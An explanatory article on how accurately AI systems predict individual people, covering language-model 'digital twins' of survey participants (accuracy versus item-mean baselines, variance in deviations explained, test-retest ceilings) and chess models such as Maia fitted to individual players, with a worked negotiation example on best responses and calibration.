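# How well AI can predict individual human decision-makers, and what prediction failures do to its strategy

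## What it means to predict a particular person

An AI system that deals with people usually acts on a prediction of what they will do. A program that bargains over a price must estimate when the other side will walk away, and an assistant that drafts letters must predict what its user would be willing to sign. Much of the recent research on these predictions uses large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text, because a researcher can describe a person to them in ordinary words and ask how that person would answer or choose.

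People who build or rely on AI to predict individual decision-makers need to know how well it predicts one particular person, as opposed to people on average. They also need to know what a party to a negotiation, a game or a political crisis should do when its prediction of the other side may be wrong. Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to either question unless the reader knows what they measure, because researchers use the word "prediction" for three quite different tasks.

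### Averages, spreads and individuals

For example, when people in a survey rate their support for a new tax from 0 to 100, one can try to predict the group's average answer, how widely the answers vary around that average, or the answer a particular person in the group will give.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey participants, expresses a person's answer as the sum of the item mean and her individual deviation. The item mean is the average human answer to that question, and the deviation is how far her answer is above or below that average. If the mean is 70 and she answers 80, her deviation is +10.

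A predictor can get the average and spread of a group's answers right and still get the individuals wrong. If a perfect set of predictions for one question were shuffled at random among the participants, the average and spread would stay the same, but most of the predictions might be assigned to the wrong person.

This difference matters for interpreting one of the field's more impressive results. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026), a paper in *Nature*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In a typical experiment, researchers show a message to a randomly chosen part of the sample, show the rest something else, and ask everybody the same question. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. According to *Der berechenbare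 Mensch*, an article on the study in the German newspaper taz, the team gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, the design of each study and profiles of invented participants, including age, education, party and political outlook. GPT-4 simulated these people's answers under each condition, and the team compared the answers across conditions.

The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as people's pooled forecasts did. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact step with the outcomes and 0 means there is no such relation. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different archive of 476 effects.

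GPT-4 might have read some of the results during training. Stafford's *Predicting human behaviour* reports an argument by Dokyun Lee, who also co-wrote *Item-Mean Surrogates*, that reproducing training data is no evidence that a model can predict new cases. Ashokkumar and colleagues have a fairly good reply, at least for the type of experiments they collected. The correlation stayed high among studies that had not been published or posted by the model's cutoff date, and Hewitt and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies.

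GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that its estimates were around twice as large as the real effects, and taz adds that human forecasters exaggerate in the same way. This error doesn't lower a correlation, so predictions of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with real effects of 1, 2 and 3 points. GPT-4's predictions also correlated less strongly with the real effects in a second archive of 15 megastudies, which are very large studies that test many interventions side by side, though pooled expert forecasts did no better there.

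GPT-4 did not need information about any particular person for any of this. An effect is a difference between two group averages, and individual deviations cancel out in each average. The simulation also could not have tested individual prediction, because its profiles described people who do not exist. Even if the profiles had described real people, a participant who saw only one version of a message would have left no record of how she would have answered after seeing the other.

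Averages are not always easy to predict either. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), Pew Research Center repeated three of its American surveys with respondents simulated by the much newer model Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated results differed from the human ones by an average of 12 percentage points. Subtraction may explain part of the contrast with the *Nature* study. If a model overestimates support for a policy by 12 points both with and without a persuasive message, the error cancels out of the estimated effect, but it remains in full for a pollster who wants to know the level of support.

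Language models also tend to predict answers that vary too little from person to person. In three of the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, the predictions for a typical question spread only 49 to 63% as widely as the human answers. Further training can help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two models on data from social science experiments, and their predictions were then 12 to 13% closer to the human distribution of answers than those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Such an improvement is useful for estimating how many people will refuse an offer, but it isn't evidence that the model can predict which people will refuse.

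### Four people and one guess

Suppose that Ana, Ben, Carla and David answer a question with 60, 70, 80 and 70. A predictor given only their average would predict 70 for everyone. It would miss Ana and Carla by 10 points each and get Ben and David exactly right, for an average error of 5 points. Several studies convert this kind of error into an accuracy score by subtracting it from 100. Here that gives 95%, which looks excellent even though the predictor had no information about how the four people differ.

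Two other predictors show how little the accuracy figure reveals.

| Predictor | Ana (60) | Ben (70) | Carla (80) | David (70) | Average error | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 for everyone | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 5 | 95% | undefined, as the predictions do not vary |
| Right values, wrong people | 70 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 90% | 0 |
| Right order, 5 points too low | 55 | 65 | 75 | 65 | 5 | 95% | 1 |

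The predictor that mixes up the people gets the average and spread exactly right but scores worse than the uniform guess. The one that guesses 5 points too low for everyone scores the same as the uniform guess, even though it puts all four people in the right order and the right distance apart. So the average error cannot distinguish a predictor that uses information about the people from one that uses information only about the question.

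Correlation across people measures whether those the predictor placed high also answered high, and it has to be calculated separately for each question. Suppose the same four people answer a second question with 20, 30, 10 and 20, and the lazy predictor now predicts the new average, 20, for everyone. If all eight answers are pooled, its predictions correlate with them at 0.96, only because the first question draws higher answers than the second. Ahn and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the item mean from both answers and predictions before correlating them. The square of that correlation is the share of the variance (the average squared deviation) in individual deviations that the predictions can account for. The average error is still needed alongside it, because a predictor that is 5 points low for everybody would correlate perfectly and could still mislead someone who has to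 set a price.

Another way to catch this problem is to compare a model's accuracy with a baseline before crediting it with knowledge about individuals. For numerical answers, the baseline prediction is the mean of the other participants' answers to the same item. For categorical answers, it is the most common answer. *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Revista Bula, describes a study in which 1,511 Serbian adults said how they would react to 56 simulated social media posts. The predictions of 27 language models matched their reactions 70.7% of the time, while always guessing the most frequent reaction would have been right about 79.3% of the time.

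The researchers then narrowed the task to predicting like or dislike, and used a measure on which answering "like" for every post scores only 50%. The best models scored about 65.5%. That score may not reflect knowledge of individuals, since a model could gain those points by recognising posts that most people dislike, and Revista Bula reports that fuller personal profiles hardly improved the predictions.

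Comparisons with a baseline are rare in this literature. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language-model predictions in place of human answers. They found that 35 checked only averages, 11 checked the spread, and 6 compared the predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions. None of those 6 reported the item mean, the average human answer to each question, as a baseline. When Ahn and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, the item mean beat the language model in all four of their datasets. This is a bad sign for digital twins, which are language models given detailed information about one real person and asked to answer or choose as that person would. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they imitate.

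It would be unfair, though, to expect a model to explain everything about a person's answers, because people do not fully agree with themselves. Ask the four again a month later and they may answer 70, 60, 80 and 70. The average has not moved, but Ana and Ben have, and the correlation between the two rounds is only 0.5. If the movement is random, no predictor can anticipate it, and the best possible result is to explain half of the variance in deviations. (Four people are far too few for a real estimate; the numbers only show the arithmetic.)

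Researchers call this limit the test-retest ceiling. Ahn and colleagues could measure it in only one dataset, in which 2,058 participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. The ceiling there was 61.2% of the variance, so a predictor that explained 30% would have captured about half of what any predictor could. Participants' inconsistency accounts for only 38.8 points of a model's shortfall, so if a model explains 5%, the other 56 points are due to the model.

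### Acting on a prediction

A wrong prediction about a survey answer makes a researcher's results somewhat less accurate, but in a negotiation a wrong prediction costs money. Suppose an AI system negotiates the sale of Maria's used bicycle with a buyer called Tom. Maria won't accept less than €200, and Tom won't pay more than €300. These limits are their reservation values, the worst price each would accept. Any price in between leaves both better off, but neither knows the other's limit.

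The system's opponent model is its estimate of what Tom wants and how he will react to an offer. The term is a little misleading, because it applies to partners as much as to rivals. Records of past sales might show that buyers of such bicycles will pay up to €250 on average, and how widely their limits vary. A dealer with a hundred bicycles could use that to set a sensible price. But Maria is selling one bicycle to one buyer, so the price she can get depends on Tom's individual deviation from the average, which is +€50.

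A best response is the strategy that has the highest payoff if the opponent model is right. If the model puts Tom's limit at €300, and Tom will accept anything up to his limit, the best response is to demand €300 and refuse to move. If his limit is really €290, the same demand loses the sale, so a small error in the estimate can eliminate the whole gain.

An equilibrium strategy, by contrast, belongs to a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only their own. Suppose Maria and Tom each secretly write down a price, and the sale goes through at the midpoint if Tom's price is at least as high as Maria's. If both write €250, Maria would lose the sale by writing more and earn less by writing less, while Tom would lose the sale by writing less and pay more by writing more. Their strategies therefore form an equilibrium, but so would any other shared price between their two limits,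 such as €220. If Maria writes €250 and Tom writes €220, Maria loses the sale even though she played an equilibrium strategy.

An equilibrium strategy would protect Maria in a two-player zero-sum game, where whatever one side wins the other loses. Suppose she and Tom have settled the price and play rock-paper-scissors, repeating any tie, to decide who pays €10 for delivery. Maria's equilibrium strategy is to pick each option at random with equal probability. This gives her an even chance whatever Tom does, so she is guaranteed to pay no more than €5 on average. If her opponent model predicts that Tom will favour rock, her best response is to play paper every time. She will then win more often than not if the model is right, but she will lose if Tom has noticed and plays scissors.

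How far Maria should lean towards the best response depends on how much she can trust the model. To judge that, she needs to know its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. If the system gives each of 100 buyers a 70% chance of accepting, about 70 of them should accept. If only 50 do, the system is overconfident, and a seller who follows its figures will push too hard. But a well-calibrated system may still be unable to distinguish Tom from other buyers. If it has learned only that 60% of all buyers accept a certain price, it can assign 60% to every buyer and be perfectly calibrated, much as the guess of 70 for everyone was 95% accurate. Maria would do better with a predictor that is well calibrated and also separates the buyers who will accept from those who will not.

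## Survey participants and their digital twins

Researchers have tested individual prediction most thoroughly on survey participants. Unlike heads of state or rival negotiators, these people will answer hundreds of questions for a modest fee, and most will answer the same questions again a few weeks later. Researchers use the second set of answers as a benchmark for the participants' digital twins.

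### Twins built from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built digital twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, asking about their childhood, family, work and opinions, with follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a questionnaire on American attitudes widely used in social science. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

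This kind of twin is simple to make. The researchers put the interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's instructions, told the model to imitate the person, and asked it survey questions. They dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, so that the model could not simply copy an answer from the transcript.

The study's first version, which used GPT-4o, reported a score of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people's personalities, explains that the twins matched the participants' answers 85% as often as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later, not that the twins got 85% of the answers right. Twins that had only demographic information reached about 70% on the same scale.

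Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. The latest version of the paper reports the raw share of survey answers that each predictor matched.

| Predictor | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, the same for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
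| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model trained on other participants' answers, with the same information | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

On the original scale, the interview twins now score 87% (69.4 divided by 79.5), and the twins with both interview and survey data score 92%. But the most common answer scores 75% on that scale (59.3 divided by 79.5). A more informative measure is how much of the distance from 59.3% to 79.5% a twin covers. The interview twins cover half of it, and the twins with both kinds of data cover two-thirds.

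This is good evidence that a language model can predict something about a particular person, and a further check supports it. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues compared each twin's answers with those of a generic respondent, the same model given no information about the person. Twins given only demographics agreed with the generic respondent 75% of the time and with their own person 61% of the time. Twins given the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic respondent 64% of the time and with their own person 73% of the time, so they were closer to the person than to the model's default.

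The demographic twins are the relevant comparison for anyone dealing with a stranger. A negotiator may know her counterpart's age, education and political party, but she can rarely question him for two hours about his life. From demographics like these, one of the newest models predicted answers about one percentage point better than guessing the same answer for everyone. She might not need the full two hours, though. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, the interview twins still matched 67.1% of answers, keeping about three-quarters of the interview's advantage over guessing the most common answer.

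Some of that advantage comes from looking up answers, since the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, even after the researchers removed the near-duplicates. If the most common answer is right as often on those questions as on the rest, looking up answers would account for roughly 4 of the 10 percentage points that the interview adds. The rest has to come from inference, for which the interviews gave a basis on about four questions in ten. For example, if a participant says she is a full-time student, the model can guess that she doesn't have a supervisor at work.

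The twins may also have more room to improve than a score of 92% suggests. Suppose someone answers yes to a question four times out of five, at random. Two of her answers will agree 68% of the time, but always predicting yes will be right 80% of the time. People's agreement with themselves is therefore a useful benchmark for matched answers, but a predictor can exceed it.

The interviews helped about as much with personality. Predicting the average score for everyone gave a typical error of 0.65 points on a five-point scale, and the twins with the most information reduced it to 0.47. When participants took the test again, their new scores typically differed from their old ones by 0.30 points. The interviews did not help with the economic games. Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and two others have a stake in Simile or a similar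 business. The researchers designed the study and collected the data before either company existed, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Five hundred questions and nineteen new studies

Park and colleagues have not published their interviews, so other researchers cannot easily try to build better twins of the same people. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a public dataset for this purpose. It covers 2,058 Americans, who spent an average of 2.4 hours answering four rounds of questions in early 2025. The first three rounds contained 500 questions on demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, together with classic experiments on errors of judgement and a pricing study. In the pricing study, people said whether they would buy various products at given prices. The fourth round repeated 88 questions from the experiments and the pricing study.

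The researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict each person's answers to those 88 questions from their answers to all the others. Its accuracy (100 minus the average error) was 71.7%. The participants' own second answers scored 81.7%, so the twins reached about 88% of retest accuracy. Random answers scored 59.2%. Accuracy stayed between 68 and 72% when the researchers changed the model, the instructions or the format of the personal data.

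Some of the errors suggest that the model answered from its own knowledge even after reading about 400 of a person's answers. Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number, 54, compared with about 10% of people. Toubia and colleagues also described a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death and protects against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of people said they would refuse it, compared with 4% of the twins. An AI system relying on these twins would expect people to be much better informed and much more willing to accept a calculated risk than they are.

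Classic experiments are also an imperfect test, because a model's training data may include descriptions of them. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 further studies, many of them new, on the same pool of people. The team, based mostly at Columbia University, registered its plans in advance. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a news article or apply for a particular job. *Science Advances* has since published a version of the work, and Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a page carrying the journal's press release, lists 1,784 participants.

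The twins run on GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 0.748, against 0.629 for random answers. Twins given only 14 demographic facts did almost as well, and the difference was not statistically significant. So the other answers, which make up nearly all of a record about 128,000 characters long, did not clearly improve accuracy.

They did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the real people, which is the better test of whether a model can tell people apart. Peng and colleagues calculated this correlation separately for each outcome and found an average of 0.197. That average is low, but the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. For the outcome "lack of control", the full record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91.

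A correlation of 0.2 looks less disappointing when compared with the results of other methods. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, to predict each outcome from the same personal records. Unlike a language model, XGBoost can't predict answers to a question until it has been trained on some people's answers to it. It needed answers from about 180 participants to match the twins' correlation, and even with 650 participants its correlation was below 0.29. They conclude that correlations above 0.3 may be unrealistic with this type of data.

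For someone who has a new question and no time to run a survey, a twin offers information that would otherwise take 180 people to obtain. But this advantage applies only to ranking people. The twins' average answer to a typical question was about as far from the truth as the average of ten randomly chosen people would be, so asking ten people would measure the general level of support just as well.

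The twins were also more accurate for participants with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views. According to the press release, they tended towards stereotypes, for instance by answering as an average woman would instead of as the particular woman they represented.

### Splitting an answer into its parts

Very similar twins of people from the same participant pool reached 88% of retest accuracy in one dataset and correlated with their human counterparts at 0.2 in another. Ahn and colleagues reanalysed both datasets, along with two others, to find out how such seemingly different results were possible.

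Suppose Carla rates a proposed law at 85 out of 100, and the item mean is 60. Her individual deviation is +25. If she would give 78 on average when asked many times, 18 points of that deviation are stable and 7 are noise. If her ratings across all questions also average 3 points higher than other people's, 3 of the 18 stable points come from that general tendency and the other 15 are specific to this question. Her answer is therefore 60 + 3 + 15 + 7.

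The repeated answers in Twin-2K-500 give an estimate of how large these parts are across the whole group. The stable share of the variance in deviations was 61.2% (the test-retest ceiling). Only 6.4 percentage points of that came from general tendencies like Carla's 3 points, and the other 54.8 were specific to the question.

Ahn and colleagues then measured how much of the deviations the models' predictions could explain.

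| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American election survey, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 210 social science experiments | Qwen2.5-14B with further training | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

(The accuracy measures differ between datasets, so they are comparable only within a row.)

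The twins' high accuracy and low correlation are therefore compatible. In Twin-2K-500, predicting the item mean for everyone reaches 92.6% of retest accuracy, so a twin can score 88 or 89% without distinguishing between people very well. The mega-study's correlation of 0.197 is consistent with a model that explains about 4% of the variance, since 0.2 squared is 0.04.

That small percentage does reflect real information about the participants. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the mega-study predictions to other people 10,000 times, the share of variance explained never rose above 0.036%. But that information makes predictions only slightly more accurate. If people's answers to a question have a standard deviation of 20 points, a predictor that explains 5.3% of the variance can at best reduce the typical error to about 19.5 points. A predictor at the test-retest ceiling would reduce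 it to about 12.5.

The model is less accurate than a guess that uses no information about individuals, even though it has some, because it also has to estimate the average. In the mega-study, its average prediction for a question differed from the item mean by 8.6 points, which added more error than its weak information about individuals removed.

The item mean comes from other people's answers to the same question, which the model never sees, so the comparison could be considered unfair. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, left comparisons with the majority answer out of their test for this reason. The objection is sound when choosing a method for a question that nobody has answered yet, but a high accuracy score still does not prove knowledge of the individual. If a few hundred people have already answered, it is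 probably sensible to start from their average and use the twin to adjust it slightly.

The model is weak mainly at predicting the question-specific part of people's answers. In Twin-2K-500, it recovered about a third of people's general tendency to answer high or low, but only about a tenth of the question-specific part. A person's own answer to the same question about four weeks earlier recovered 58% of that part. It did not recover all of it because the earlier answer contains noise too.

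Other studies that calculate the correlation question by question found equally low values. Ahn and colleagues cite a median of 0.028 from *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), and averages between 0.08 and 0.29 from a study that varied how much the model knew about each participant.

### More information, newer models and further training

In the mega-study, GPT-4.1 made better predictions when it had more information about the person, but even with the full record it remained far below the ceiling. It explained 0.1% of the variance in deviations with no personal information, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record.

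Ahn and colleagues scored GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro on the mega-study questions. The predictions from all four models explained less than GPT-4.1's, between 2.2 and 3.4%. In Twin-2K-500, the best untrained combination of model, instructions and format reached 6.2%.

Jia and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on 500 Dutch participants in the LISS panel, a long-running survey that questions the same households repeatedly. The models used what participants had said before 2023 to predict their answers to the panel's regular questionnaires in 2023. Without any personal information, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers. With 34 background facts such as age, income bracket and household type, the three models tested matched between 48.6% and 51.5%. Gemini 3 Flash achieved the best result, 53.6%, when it also received a summary of the person's past answers and a selection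 of those most closely related to the new question.

Years of answers added less than six points, and the gain could be smaller against a tougher baseline. The 47.8% comes from GPT-5.4's own guesses at what a Dutch person would say, and always choosing the most common human answer might well have scored higher. The study also found the models were least accurate for people with unusual patterns of answers. That is a problem for anyone who wants individual predictions, because a guess based on the average is most misleading for these people.

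It is less clear whether the format of the information matters. Replacing the interviews with bullet-point summaries lowered the accuracy of Park and colleagues' twins by less than one percentage point. Summarising the Twin-2K-500 records lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points in the original tests, but Peng and colleagues found no significant difference between summaries and full records. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), which tested two small versions of GPT-5.4 on 100 of the Twin-2K-500 participants, interprets this mixed evidence as a sign that accuracy depends on how researchers organise the information as well as on how much they keep.

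Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, had larger effects, some of them harmful. The Columbia team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers. The spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model assigned much of this variety to the wrong people. Its predictions explained much less of the question-specific part (1.7 points of the variance in deviations, down from 4.3), and the error in the average prediction grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points.

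One of the models that Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained on 170 social science experiments explained 7.6% of the deviations in those experiments, but only 0.7% in 40 experiments it had not seen. GPT-4o-mini, without that training, explained 1.8% in the same 40.

Park and colleagues had much more success. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model that anyone can download, on some participants' interviews and answers and tested it on other participants. Its score rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, the highest of any predictor in their study. When they trained it with demographics alone, it reached only 62.2%, so the personal information clearly mattered. However, the training included the same questions as the test. Such training may not always help, either. Toubia and colleagues lightly fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 500 of their participants, and it then explained 0.5 points of the question-specific part, down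 from 5.7 for the original model.

### Missing information or a weak model

A better model might predict a person's answers more accurately, but only if the records contain the information needed and the current model fails to use it.

Ahn and colleagues applied ridge regression, a standard statistical method that predicts an answer from a weighted sum of many facts about a person, to the records used to build the twins. It explained 15.4% of the variance in deviations in Twin-2K-500 and 9.0% in the mega-study, compared with 5.3% and 4.4% for the language models. Like XGBoost, ridge regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same question. Even so, the result shows that the records contained information about individuals that the language models did not turn into correct predictions.

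Taking the Twin-2K-500 figures at face value, the language model missed about 56 of the 61 percentage points that were stable. Ridge regression recovered about 10 of those 56 from the records, leaving 46 that neither method recovered. A more flexible method might recover some of them, because ridge regression can only add up separate facts and used only the demographic and numerical answers. But the records probably lack the information needed to recover much of the rest. Answers to a personality test and logic puzzles may be of very little use in predicting whether someone would pay a certain price for a certain product, however good the model.

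Comparing types of question supports the same conclusion. On ten questions about participants' own support for government policies, the model recovered about a quarter of the stable question-specific part. On 29 questions from other tasks, it recovered less than 1%, although people's answers were almost as stable. The records include each person's party and political outlook, which are much more relevant to policies than to a puzzle about probabilities. Ahn and colleagues caution that this comparison alone can't show whether the information was missing or the model failed to use it.

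It also seems to contradict the mega-study, in which correlations were particularly low for political outcomes. The questions may explain the difference. Someone's party is a good guide to whether she supports deporting people who are in the country illegally, one of the ten policies, but a poorer guide to what she thinks of a person who donates to both parties, one of the topics in the mega-study. If so, "politics" is too broad a category for judging where twins can be trusted, and it would be better to ask whether the model has information relevant to the particular question.

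Evidence also suggests that language models make poor use of the information they do have. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, gave models either a person's writing or actual personality scores. In many configurations, the predictions stayed close to what the models would predict for people in general. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

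The Serbian study of reactions to social media posts is another example. *Can you out-predict the AI?*, a web page presenting the results, compares the language models with a simple program that learns which words in a profile and a post tend to go with a like. The simple program was better at predicting whether a particular person would like a post that was new to it, and its confidence matched its success rate more closely. It beat GPT-5.2, the best of the 27 language models, by a modest 0.064 on a scale where 0 means no predictive power and 1 means perfect prediction.

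The language models in that study did outperform programs that used demographic information but not the text. However, they correctly predicted 67.9% of reactions to positively framed posts and only 54.8% of reactions to negative ones. That weakness is a reason for caution when using them to predict who will object to a proposal.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models released before the middle of 2026. Of the studies here, only the one by Park and colleagues used a later model, and its results were the most favourable. Given the interviews and survey answers, Claude Opus 5.5 matched 72.8% of answers, about the same as a conventional program (72.6%) that had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. In Twin-2K-500, the language model did much worse than the conventional program it was compared with. The newest models may therefore make better use of the information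 they are given.

The model is unlikely to be the main reason for the better result, though. Qwen3.5-27B, a far smaller model, scored 69.0% with the same information and no special training, and GPT-4o had already produced the original figure of 85% of retest. GPT-3, the oldest model in Ahn and colleagues' comparison, explained the largest share of deviations, on four questions about political attitudes. In all these cases, the questions were close to the information the model had about the person. In Park and colleagues' study, people had talked for two hours about their lives and opinions, and the survey then asked about the same subjects.

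None of these studies tested Claude Opus 5.5, or any other model from the second half of 2026, on the Twin-2K-500 or mega-study questions, so we don't know how well such a model would predict answers to questions less similar to those in a person's record. For now, the best predictor of an answer in Twin-2K-500 is the same person's earlier answer to the same question. Researchers rarely repeat a survey question often enough to have that earlier answer, whereas a regular chess player may leave a record of many thousands of similar decisions.

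## Predicting a chess player from past games

Chess websites record every move their users make, so researchers can test predictions about one person thousands of times. Most of this research uses games from Lichess, a free site that gives each player a rating based on past results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three-quarters of the time.

### The human move instead of the best move

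Chess programs such as Stockfish look for the strongest move, which is often not the one a person plays. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a program built to predict the human move. Maia uses the same kind of neural network as AlphaZero, which became stronger than any human by playing against itself, but Maia learned from millions of games between people. For each position in training, the network assigns a probability to every possible move, and training then adjusts the network to make the move the person played more probable. Training treats bad moves the same as good ones, so the network also learns which mistakes are common.

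The researchers trained nine versions of Maia, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900. Their main measure was move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played. The lowest score was 46%, when the version trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. That equalled the best score at any level by either Stockfish or Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

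Newer models have replaced the original Maia. Maia-2 (2024) covers all rating levels with one network, and *Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-3, trained on Lichess games played between January 2023 and July 2025. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) compared the two on the same positions. For players rated 1500 to 1800, Maia-2 matched 51.3% of moves and the larger version of Maia-3 matched 55.1%.

In a given position, each of these general models makes the same prediction for everyone with the same rating. They are therefore the baseline for models of individual players, as the item mean was for digital twins.

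### Thousands of games by one person

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020, final version 2022), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues further trained a separate copy of Maia on the games of each of 400 players. The players had steady ratings between 1000 and 2000 and had each played at least 20,000 games. The researchers set aside a tenth of each player's games for testing and ignored the first ten plies (moves by one side) of each game. The personal models matched 4 to 5 percentage points more of their players' moves than the general version of Maia closest to each player's rating.

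The team also built models for people who had played fewer games.

| Games played | General Maia | Personal model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

With 1,000 games, personal training made the predictions worse, probably because the model learned accidental features of a small sample. The training needed fewer games than the players had played, though, since the median player in the 5,000-game group contributed only 2,432 games to it.

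The personal models did more than memorise each player's favourite openings. They kept their advantage over the general models throughout the game, even though only 0.02% of positions had appeared in training by the 30th ply. They also kept it for moves of every quality, from the best move to serious blunders. They did predict moves more accurately in positions from the training games than in new ones, much as a person's earlier answer to a survey question predicts their next answer to it better than a digital twin does. Both the personal and the general models were well calibrated.

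A gain of 4 to 5 percentage points means only about one more correct prediction in every 20 to 25 moves, and the personal models were still wrong on more than 40% of moves. Some of that error is unavoidable because, as Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. They don't estimate the highest accuracy this inconsistency allows.

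### Twenty games by one person

Playing 5,000 games takes around 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. Tang and colleagues therefore developed Maia4All, which needs only about 20 games from a new player.

The researchers first retrained Maia-2 on frequent players from every rating level, called "prototypes", and gave each one a list of numbers describing how that person plays. For a new player, a second network selects the most similar prototypes and combines their lists into a starting list. Training then adjusts this list to fit the new player's games and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

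With 20 games, Maia4All matched 53.2% of the new players' moves, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2. The blend of prototypes alone reached 51.7%, so most of the gain came from fitting the player's own games. Using 500 games instead of 20 raised accuracy by less than half a point, to 53.7%. Maia4All's gain with 20 games was about as large as the older method's for players with 5,000 games, but far smaller than the 5-point gain for players with 40,000.

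Describing each player by a short list of numbers also makes it practical to model many people. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) did this for 47,864 Lichess players, using about 12 seconds of computing time per player instead of the 20 minutes that a separate network takes. Average accuracy rose from 54.4% with the general model to 59.0%. The general model received only the board, not the player's rating, so some of that gain may come from learning how strong each player is. Accuracy for individual players ranged from 45% to 69%, which suggests some people are much more predictable than others.

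### Stronger players

The gains are much smaller for top players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues did not get comparable improvements when they tried to model grandmasters. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the 20th century, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, and average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%.

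Carlson's system, Matilda, takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely and adjusts their probabilities using Stockfish's evaluations. It can also use a list of 32 numbers describing the player. For players rated above 3000, Maia-3 alone predicted 61.1% of moves correctly. Adding Stockfish's evaluations and training on elite games raised this to 68.2%, and adding the 32 numbers raised it only to 68.4%. This suggests that such strong players find the best move so often that knowing which moves are good helps far more than knowing who is playing.

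Across all players rated above 2500, giving the model the player's identity left its accuracy unchanged at 62.8%. It raised the probability that the model typically assigned to the move played from about 34.3% to 34.4%. This improvement came mostly in the opening and disappeared when players had less than ten seconds left.

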